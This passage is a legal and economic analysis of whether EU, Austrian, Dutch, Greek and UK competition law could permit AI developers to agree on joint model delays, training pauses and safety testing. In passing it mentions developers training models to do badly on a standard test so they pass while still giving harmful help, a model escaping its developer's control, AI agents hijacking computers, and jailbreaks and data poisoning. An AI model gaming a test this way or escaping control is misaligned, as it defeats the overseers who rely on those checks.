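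The rule against significant harm complicates an agreement to delay a model that is good at breaking into software, because the same model is good at finding the flaws that need repair. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems. Holding back such a model may protect hospitals from attackers who would have used it, but leave their software open to attackers who don't need it. A sensible joint delay would therefore let trusted defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

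The Greek procedure takes about four and a half months, which is longer than the joint delay itself, so the developers would have to get a letter for the standing agreement before any model failed a test. The HCC rejects hypothetical requests, but this one should qualify as real if the developers had a date for signing the agreement, even though they could not know when a test would trigger a delay.

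The HCC is unlikely to issue a letter for the training pause because it would have to explain why the pause is lawful. It accepts applications on public-interest grounds, but a public interest cannot take a restriction by object outside the ban, so the HCC would need to find that the pause met all four conditions for an exemption.

### The AI Act as a binding rule

The Dutch binding-rule route has an obvious attraction for AI developers, because it has no fair share test and the EU has already passed a law on AI safety. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the EU. As Constantin summarises it, their developers must:

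- test the models adversarially, using standardised protocols, and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay

These duties have bound developers since 2 August 2025, and the EU did not change them when it simplified the Act in the summer of 2026. But the ACM's route also requires a rule to be sufficiently precise, and most of Article 55 is too vague to qualify.

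The duty to reduce systemic risks is general, like the instruction to shipyards to take reasonable care of the environment. Two developers could both obey it while installing quite different safeguards. The duty to protect the models against cyberattacks is equally general. By contrast, the Dutch waste collectors could cite a duty to separate waste into at least two streams, which is easy to check.

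The testing and reporting duties are better candidates. Developers could agree that each will carry out adversarial tests, document them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They could not use this route to agree on a pass mark, because the law doesn't specify one. A code of practice describes the duties in more detail, but it is not a binding rule because developers can choose whether to sign it.

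The reporting duty doesn't help the warning agreement either, because the Act requires developers to tell the AI Office about an incident but not to tell each other.

The route also requires that authorities have not fully implemented or enforced the rule. Developers could make a strong case for this from August 2025 to August 2026, because the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

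That power alone probably doesn't rule out this route. Dutch authorities could have enforced the waste rules more fully but had not, and the garden centres got their approval even though the food safety authority was inspecting growers. Both decisions depended on whether people were obeying the law in practice. AI developers would need evidence that some companies were skipping the tests and that the AI Office was letting them.

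The developers would have trouble proving widespread neglect of Article 55. After only four months, a lack of fines could mean that the Commission is ignoring violations, that it is still investigating them or that there are none. The garden centres had complained about growers and the waste collectors about customers, but the AI developers would be describing violations by companies like themselves, and might have to start with evidence from their own records.

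This route also poses a diplomatic problem, because the ACM would have to accept that the Commission was failing to enforce an EU law. The Commission considers such agreements unnecessary and could take over the case.

The Austrian model treats legal duties in almost the opposite way, because the BWB normally gives no credit for meeting a legal minimum. Suppose the testing agreement has two parts. The developers promise first to carry out the adversarial tests that the AI Act requires, and second to keep a model's most dangerous biological knowledge away from unverified users, which the Act does not specifically require.

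| Part of the agreement | Dutch binding-rule route | Austrian test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the Act requires | Possible, if authorities do not fully enforce the duty | Normally fails |
| A safeguard beyond the Act | Fails | Can pass |

A small developer that cannot afford its own specialists in biological weapons might still get credit for the required tests under the BWB's exception for companies that cannot comply alone, but Google would have difficulty making that argument.

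Each new legal duty would therefore move part of the agreement from one row of the table to the other. This could narrow the developers' Austrian exemption, even if they welcomed the law for safety reasons.

### The joint delay in numbers

Suppose a model fails its test and the joint delay costs users €200 million because they have to wait for better products. The delay also slightly lowers the chance of a disaster that would cause €1 trillion in losses. The value of this benefit is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

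| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Expected benefit | Cost to users | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | €100 million | €200 million | −€100 million |
| 0.02 percentage points | €200 million | €200 million | zero |
| 0.05 percentage points | €500 million | €200 million | +€300 million |

The delay breaks even at 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. An authority that accepted an estimate of 0.05 points would approve it, and one that accepted 0.01 would not. Those estimates differ by only 4 in 10,000, so someone would have to observe tens of thousands of similar delays to learn from experience which was right.

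The size of the loss matters just as much. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the loss were €300 billion instead of €1 trillion, the delay would need to reduce the risk by about 0.07 points, so a reduction of 0.05 would not be enough. In Constantin's account, Amodei's warning doesn't include a probability, which the calculation needs.

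The ACM could avoid many such arguments in its environmental cases because carbon dioxide has a price. A tonne does the same damage whichever factory emits it, companies can measure how many tonnes they avoid, and economists can base the price on government targets. The network operators could therefore use €100 a tonne without settling how much damage climate change will do.

AI risk has no unit comparable to a tonne of pollution. A test might show that a model completes 60% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack, but nobody knows how to convert that percentage into a probability of disaster, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. The effect of a delay also depends on what other developers do in the meantime, whereas a laundry's filter works regardless of what other laundries do. No government has set a target for the remaining risk, so economists cannot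 use the cost of meeting such a target to price it.

The BWB's rule that uncertain goals do not count makes this worse. If the delay reduced the risk of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, it would prevent one in 5 cases out of 10,000 and make no difference in the rest. On a literal reading of the rule, the benefit would therefore be zero even if the disaster cost €100 trillion, and the joint delay would always fail.

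A better reading would treat the lower risk itself as the benefit. A smoke alarm makes a house safer even if there is never a fire, and the owner doesn't have to prove there will be one to justify buying it. The BWB's acceptance of estimates with upper and lower bounds supports this reading, but its requirement that environmental damage be sufficiently likely in the near future counts against it.

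Even on the better reading, the companies have the burden of proof. If their experts put the reduction between 0.01 and 0.05 points, the result lies between a loss of €100 million and a gain of €300 million. The BWB could reasonably say that the companies hadn't shown a benefit. An exemption for AI safety would need a rule for this situation, because it would probably be normal.

### Is fair share really the problem?

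The calculation so far counts benefits to everyone, as the Austrian test does. The traditional test counts only the users' share, which for the van makers was 1% of the clean-air benefit. The users' share would be larger for AI because many of the people a disaster would hurt also use AI, directly or through products and services that depend on it.

If the losses would fall evenly on the population, the required reduction in risk depends on how many of the potential victims are users:

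| Potential victims who are users | Reduction needed to compensate users fully |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.025 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.04 percentage points |
| 1% | 2 percentage points |

At an overlap of 80%, the traditional test is only slightly stricter than the Austrian one. The Austrian legal fiction would change the result only if the delay reduced the risk by at least 0.02 but less than 0.025 points, because a larger reduction would satisfy both tests and a smaller one would satisfy neither. Nobody can estimate the reduction that precisely.

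The overlap may be smaller than this suggests. If a disaster would hurt people all over the world and only one in eight of them used the models, the developers would need a reduction of 0.16 points. The fair-share condition would then be a serious obstacle again, though a much smaller one than for the van makers. The overlap would also be small if the danger threatened a particular group, such as the customers of one bank whose software the model could break into.

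Other conditions seem more troublesome, starting with proof. Every test that weighs benefits against costs requires it, whoever receives the benefits, so the developers would still lack the same probability if the fair share condition were removed.

The indispensability condition is also hard to meet. Developers have a good general argument that they cannot slow down alone. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani reports. (The subscribers' lawyers cite the same statement as an early sign of the alleged agreement.) But the condition applies to each restriction separately, and some of what the developers want doesn't need an agreement. For example, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI then said it would do the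 same.

The joint delay is easy to justify for a model that failed its test, but harder to justify for a rival's model. The rival could say that similar models often share the same flaw, which would justify a delay until it had checked its own. If the check takes two weeks, the remaining 76 days need another reason. The developers might argue that a company would hide a failed test if it expected its rivals to overtake it during the repairs. That is a serious argument, but an independent evaluator runs the tests, so a failure would be difficult to hide.

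The training pause also has to work despite the developers who don't join. Just Security reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. A six-month pause could use up most or all of that lead. Some followers would slow down too, because they distill the leaders' models, but the developers in the agreement would need evidence of how much. Outsiders catching up during the pause would be a version of the waterbed effect that defeated the Dutch coal deal. Anthropic itself warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

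The warning and testing agreements easily meet the condition that some competition must remain, because the companies can still compete on price and quality. The joint delay should also meet it, since the developers would keep selling their existing models. During the training pause, they could still compete on price, speed and customer service, but not on training the most capable model, which is where much of the competition takes place. The BWB might accept this for six months, provided competition recovered afterwards.

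Developers outside the pause would preserve some of that competition, which makes this condition easier to meet and the others harder. If most of the serious competitors join, the pause may reduce the risk but leaves little competition in training. If several stay out, customers can still choose among new models, but the developers that paused have to explain what their pause achieved.

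## Writing an AI safety exemption: the choices and the objections

A government that wants to protect an agreement like the joint delay has to choose a legal instrument before it writes the conditions. An authority can adopt some instruments within months, but these bind almost nobody except the authority itself. Instruments that bind courts across the EU take much longer.

### Six possible instruments

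| Instrument | Who adopts it | How long it takes | Binds the enforcing authority? | Binds other authorities? | Binds courts and damages claimants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statute | A national parliament | About 15 months in Austria | Yes, if the agreement does not affect trade between member states | Only in that country, with the same limit | Only in that country, with the same limit |
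| National non-enforcement rule | A national competition authority | Just over three years in the Netherlands, including two abandoned drafts | In principle | No | No |
| No-action letter | A national authority with the power to issue one | About four and a half months in Greece, on paper | Until it revokes the letter | No | No |
| Commission guidelines or guidance letter | The Commission | No deadline | Guidelines do, a letter only informally | No | No |
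| EU block exemption | The Commission, if the Council has authorised it | Probably more than a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU legislation | The Council, usually with the European Parliament | More than three years for the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column can matter more to a company than its own authority's promise not to act. If the joint delay costs users €200 million, a Dutch-style rule would prevent action by the authority, but the developers could still face claims for that amount. A block exemption would stop the claims, although the Commission could still withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement that proved harmful.

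Felstead describes a similar trade-off in the United States. Legislation would give the most durable protection, but Congress is often gridlocked. The antitrust agencies could publish guidance sooner, but private plaintiffs could still sue and a new administration could change it. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI developers had not asked for a review partly because they feared getting no clear answer.

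US law also offers partial protection. Under a 1993 act on cooperative research, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are liable for only the actual damages, not triple. Courts must also weigh the venture's benefits before ruling it illegal. The damages rule would change little in Europe, where claimants can already recover only their actual losses.

### A clause on the Austrian pattern

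A national parliament could add a clause like this to its cartel statute:

> 1. Consumers also receive a fair share if the gain from an agreement substantially reduces the risk of serious harm from AI. Finding or repairing a dangerous flaw in a model counts as technical progress.
> 2. Serious harm means at least 100 deaths or €1 billion in losses from one event or several connected events.
> 3. A reduction is substantial if the central estimate of its expected value to the public exceeds the harm to competition. An independent evaluator makes this estimate, subtracting any new risk of serious harm that the agreement creates, and publishes it with a range.
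> 4. Paragraph 1 does not cover agreements on prices or wages, or agreements to divide customers or markets. It covers a limit on developing or releasing models only if a model has failed a test that the evaluator published in advance, and only for up to 90 days.
> 5. Protection starts when the companies publish the agreement and ends after two years. The Cartel Court may end it earlier.

Like the Austrian original, the clause replaces only the fair share condition. The second sentence of paragraph 1 addresses the objection that waiting improves nothing by giving credit for what developers find or repair during a delay.

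Paragraph 2 defines the benefit by the size of the harm. The Austrian guidelines instead list kinds of benefit, and a legislature could similarly name dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. A list is easier to apply but would soon be out of date. Without a harm threshold or a list, a developer could call almost any feature a safety measure, including a filter for swear words. The two figures are placeholders. A lower financial threshold would also cover ordinary cyberattacks, against which companies already have strong reasons to protect their customers. The paragraph also drops the Austrian requirement that damage be likely in the near future, because a rare catastrophe would seldom meet it.

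The hardest choice is what to do when experts disagree. Suppose the evaluator thinks the joint delay lowers the risk of a €1 trillion disaster by 0.01 to 0.05 percentage points, with a central estimate of 0.03. The delay costs users €200 million.

| Estimate that decides | Expected benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €100 million | fails |
| Central | €300 million | passes |
| Highest | €500 million | passes |

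A rule based on the lowest estimate would block most agreements to prevent rare disasters, since somebody can nearly always argue that the effect is close to zero, while a rule based on the highest would approve nearly everything. The central estimate avoids both extremes, but it is still a judgement, and a different evaluator might put it at 0.015 and reject the same agreement. This uncertainty is a good reason to limit the delay to 90 days, which keeps the harm from it small.

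The Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde expects companies to support their figures with reliable sources, such as independent scientific studies and audited data. Few such sources exist for AI catastrophes, so it matters more who makes the estimate. The developers know their models best, but they want the exemption. A competition authority is neutral but has little experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. An outside evaluator has the expertise but may not want to disappoint the companies that pay it. The authority could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the developers a fixed fee.

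Under Austria's no-significant-harm rule, an agreement to delay a model that is good at hacking could fail to qualify for an exemption because defenders would go without the model, even if the delay saves lives overall. Paragraph 3 instead has the evaluator subtract the danger the delay creates from its benefit.

A good starting point for paragraph 4 is a list by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, quoted in comments to the US agencies. Abbott would deny protection to bare agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, restraints unrelated to the project's legitimate aims, unjustified rules that shut others out, and unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. The clause would not protect two developers who agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more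 safety research, or who agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work. Felstead uses both as examples of conduct that US law would probably condemn despite the good intentions.

A complete ban on limiting output would also rule out the joint delay. Felstead suggested a narrow exception in US law for development pauses that respond to a specific risk and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Paragraph 4 adopts that idea but does not cover the training pause, which lasts six months and does not depend on a failed test.

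### A rule on the Dutch pattern

A competition authority could publish the following rule without waiting for parliament:

> 1. The authority will in principle not investigate an agreement between AI developers further if it appears that:
>    - the agreement helps to meet a safety target that a public body has published, at a reasonable cost to users;
>    - the developers need the agreement to meet the target;
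>    - the agreement's benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm to competition, and users receive an appreciable part of them;
>    - the developers continue to compete with each other.
> 2. This rule does not cover agreements on prices, wages or customers, or limits on output that the target does not require.
> 3. Any developer may join on equal terms. The parties publish the agreement and appoint a monitor that the authority approves.
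> 4. The authority will in principle not fine companies that follow this rule in good faith. It may withdraw protection with 30 days' notice, or at once if they gave false information.
> 5. The rule expires after three years unless the authority renews it.

The public target is the main difference from the statutory clause. For instance, a government could cap how much help any public model gives unverified users with pathogen design, as measured by a standard test. Developers could then show that their safeguards meet the target without estimating the probability of a pandemic. The competition authority would also not have to decide how safe AI should be.

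But somebody has to set the target first, and a bad test could make it worthless. If developers trained their models to do badly on the standard questions, the models could meet the target and still help with slightly different questions. The public body would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Until a target existed, the authority could use informal guidance for agreements that hardly restrict competition, such as agreements to exchange warnings.

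The 30 days' notice fills a gap in the Greek scheme, which guarantees companies no time to adapt when they lose a letter. It also prevents protection for a joint delay from ending overnight, which might lead several AI developers to rush to release the models they had held back.

### Keeping an exemption under control

Openness should mean more than a right to join. A testing programme that costs €5 million per model is a minor expense for a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion, but half the annual revenue of one that earns €10 million. The leading developers could publish the tests and charge members in proportion to revenue. Developers should also be able to use the results without joining, since a small one may not have staff to spare for meetings.

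The monitor would check what developers do after signing, including whether they stray into discussing products and prices. It could also pass messages between them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* describes an older US safe harbour for exchanging information. The agencies withdrew it in 2023, and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants them to restore it. Under the safe harbour, a third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to have at least five contributors, none with more than 25% of the weight.

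Only the first of these conditions suits the warning agreement. A warning about a dangerous flaw comes from one company and is useless after three months. The other conditions were meant for data that rivals could use to coordinate their prices. An AI exemption could instead list what developers may share, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and signs of data poisoning (deliberate corruption of training data). The Competitive Enterprise Institute says the US agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity information does not adequately cover these.

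Publication lets customers and excluded rivals see what the companies have agreed. It should cover the rules, the members and the monitor's findings, but not details of flaws that attackers could use. The BWB also advises whoever asks for its view to pass the original answer to every participant. The same practice would help smaller members of an AI agreement, who might otherwise see only a larger rival's summary of what the authority had allowed.

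Time limits need to fit the restriction. An agreement to exchange warnings could run for years, while a delay should end once the developers repair the flaw, even if that takes only a week. As for revocation, a draft US bill by the Law Reform Institute would grant immunity for sharing safety information but let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. A European version could likewise protect companies for what they did in good faith while letting the authority end the agreement.

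### Britain's rule for climate agreements

An authority can widen the fair share test for one specific danger, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has done for climate change. Now that the UK has left the EU, the CMA does not have to follow the Commission's approach when it applies UK law. Its *Green agreements guidance* appeared in October 2023, eight days after the Dutch rule. The CMA normally counts only the benefits to buyers, but it may count the benefits to all UK consumers if an agreement helps to combat climate change.

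The ACM proposed something similar in its drafts but later only promised not to investigate. The CMA applies the wider test as part of the legal exemption, so companies that meet it can argue in court that their agreement is lawful, though the court does not have to agree.

According to Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*, the CMA gave three reasons for treating climate change differently: the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and binding national and international commitments. It did not extend the approach to biodiversity. The law firm Freshfields reports that the CMA considered biodiversity loss broadly similar in many respects but thought its causes were more diverse.

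The first reason would apply to AI catastrophe, and perhaps the second would too, but governments have no binding targets for AI risk as they do for emissions. The causes of AI catastrophe also vary, from terrorists misusing a model to a model escaping its developer's control. By the CMA's reasoning, AI safety looks more like biodiversity than climate change. The CMA's guidance would not cover AI safety agreements in any case, because it applies only to environmental ones.

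In its response to the draft, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb asked the CMA to count benefits worldwide and to include other major environmental harms with worldwide effects. Counting only UK benefits severely restricts a British climate agreement, since British buyers may pay the whole cost while nearly all the benefit goes abroad. This restriction would matter less for an agreement between the leading AI developers, because their foreign users would share the burden of a delay.

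Even the CMA's permissive guidance lists restrictions on quality or innovation among the agreements that are very likely to be unlawful, which would be a problem for a training pause.

### Would cooperating companies do less for safety?

Some economists object that an exemption could defeat its own purpose. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, modelled two companies that sell similar products to buyers who will pay more for a sustainable one. The companies first choose how sustainable to make their products and then how much to produce. The price of the first company's product is:

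p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Here a is the basic level of demand, v₁ is the product's sustainability, q₁ and q₂ are the two companies' outputs, and γ measures how easily buyers can replace one product with the other. Raising sustainability to v₁ costs the company rv₁²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.

A later paper by Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, gives formulas for the results. Suppose that a is 100 above the cost of making one unit, r is 2 and γ is 0.5:

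| What the companies decide together | Sustainability of each product | Output of each company | Consumers' gain | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 3,878 | 1,850 |
| Sustainability | 19.0 | 47.6 | 3,401 | 1,905 |
| Output | 33.3 | 44.4 | 2,963 | 1,852 |

When the companies agree on sustainability, they invest less in it. A company acting alone invests partly to win customers from its rival. When the two decide together, one company's gain is the other's loss, so that reason to invest disappears. In this example their profits rise by 3% and consumers lose 12%. This is a problem for policies like the Dutch drafts, which would have let companies coordinate on sustainability as long as they kept competing on price and output.

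An agreement on output makes the products more sustainable. Each company invests more because competition no longer erodes the extra money that buyers will pay for a better product. But the companies also produce less, which harms consumers. In the 2017 model, consumers can still gain overall. In the extended version, Schinkel and colleagues found that whenever consumers would gain from an output agreement, the companies would earn less than by competing, so they would not sign it. They also cite a result by Schinkel and Treuren that such an agreement always harms consumers when there are more than two companies.

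Schinkel and Treuren turned this work into a broader attack on "green antitrust", which they called friendly fire in the fight against climate change. In a presentation that cites their essay, Schinkel (2023) urged authorities to stay "tough" and demand full compensation for consumers. Schinkel warned that the more widely an authority counts benefits, "the thinner the green coating becomes". For example, if a price increase costs buyers €50 million, and buyers are a quarter of the public and get a quarter of the benefit, the companies need a green improvement worth €200 million when only buyers' benefits count, but only €50 million when everyone's do. An Austrian-style exemption therefore lets companies offer a smaller improvement for the same price increase. Schinkel would prefer authorities to pursue polluting cartels, mergers and abuses, and governments to use targeted subsidies.

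Supporters of exemptions reply that going first can be a disadvantage. In the model, a company that invests attracts buyers, but an Austrian laundry that fitted filters alone would lose business. Competition therefore produces no filters, so an agreement cannot make things worse. Schinkel and Spiegel acknowledge that their model leaves out benefits to people who do not buy the product.

This reply works only for companies that want a cleaner river, or fear a stricter law, and cannot afford to act alone. If customers will not pay for filters, laundries that care only about profit have no reason to install them, whether alone or by agreement.

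How much of this applies to AI depends on the kind of safety. The economists' warning applies well to safety that customers will pay for, such as fewer mistakes or better resistance to attacks on their data, because developers compete to provide it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a US safe harbour to include "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. But competition gives developers a reason to fix this flaw, and an agreement on how much effort to spend on it could leave users with worse models.

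Catastrophic risk is closer to the example of the laundries' river. A subscriber who switches to a more cautious developer may get a less capable model but barely reduces the danger to the world. Few people will pay much for that, so developers get little reward for preventing disasters. They may still want to prevent them, because their own staff and investors would suffer too, and several have said that they would slow down if their rivals did. Such statements are easy to make, however, so an exemption that relies on them needs an outside check on what the developers do.

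An accident at one developer could also frighten customers away from all of them. Schinkel and Spiegel allow for such spillovers by letting one company's investment raise demand for its rival's product. In their model, an agreement on investment then increases investment if the spillover is more than half of γ. When γ is 0.5, each euro of value that investment adds to a company's own product must add more than 25 cents to its rival's. When the products are closer substitutes and γ is 0.9, it must add more than 45 cents. Preventing a disaster that would turn the public against AI could plausibly meet this condition, but reducing one chatbot's hallucinations probably would not.

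The model's pessimistic result depends on companies jointly fixing the level of investment, which suggests that an agreement should set only a minimum. If each company remains free to do more, it can still use better safety to win customers. A low minimum may achieve little. Any minimum could do some harm if everyone came to treat it as good enough, so the monitor should watch for members that reduce their own safety work after joining.

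### Cover for a cartel, protection for incumbents

Companies could disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety agreement. Suppose the leading developers agree not to release any models that people can download and modify. They could argue sincerely that users can strip the safeguards from such models, but they would also get rid of free alternatives to their paid products. Bad motives would be hard to prove, and customers would be no better off if the motives were good. Under the statutory clause, nobody has to determine the developers' motives, because a developer could hold back a model under the agreement only after a relevant failed test, and only for a limited time.

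An agreement can entrench leading firms without looking like a cartel. Even if membership is voluntary, large customers may start to demand a certificate that only members can obtain. A small developer would then have to pay for tests that its larger rivals designed around their own models. Pooling computing power and test results would ease this burden on smaller developers, as Felstead notes, but only if the leaders share them. The authority could refuse or withdraw protection if outsiders could not get their models tested at a reasonable price.

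The risk that an exemption will delay regulation is harder to remove by drafting. A government that sees companies cooperating may decide to put off a law, and some supporters of an exemption hope it will. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that a safe harbour would "limit the need for heavy-handed regulation". If the cooperation then fails, the public will have given up competition and still have no law.

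Others see regulation and cooperation as complementary. *Sustainability Agreements in the EU* (Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret, 2023) reports that the Commission gives regulation the main role but accepts that cooperation can address market failures that regulation does not fully cure. Concurrences (2023), a competition law publisher, gave inadequate regulation as one reason for competition policy to take account of sustainability. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary exemption while a legislature works on rules, but a weaker one for a permanent exemption that removes the urgency to legislate. An expiry date would force legislators to return to the question. The authority could also end protection for any safeguard that a new law made compulsory, since the developers would no longer need an agreement to adopt it.

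### Does existing law already allow enough?

The simplest objection is that nobody needs an exemption. Felstead, who favours reform, concedes that joint testing, incident reports and shared research might well survive a challenge under US law. European experience supports this objection, because most of the Dutch approvals needed no special treatment. Conventus Law described the ACM's early cases as "not very spectacular or ground-breaking".

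Developers can reply that legal uncertainty alone discourages cooperation, but a clear answer from an authority would remedy that. Mills & Reeve's *Going green* explained, for example, that the CMA was expected to publish summaries of the agreements it reviewed, with an assessment of risks and solutions, so that others could copy them. Developers could learn from similar summaries for AI how to exchange warnings or run common tests, and no law would have to change.

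The same method would help less with a joint delay. An authority can explain how to share a list of jailbreaks safely, but explanation cannot turn a limit on releasing competing products into an ordinary exchange of information. To agree on a delay, developers need either an exemption that courts will respect or a law that requires them all to wait.
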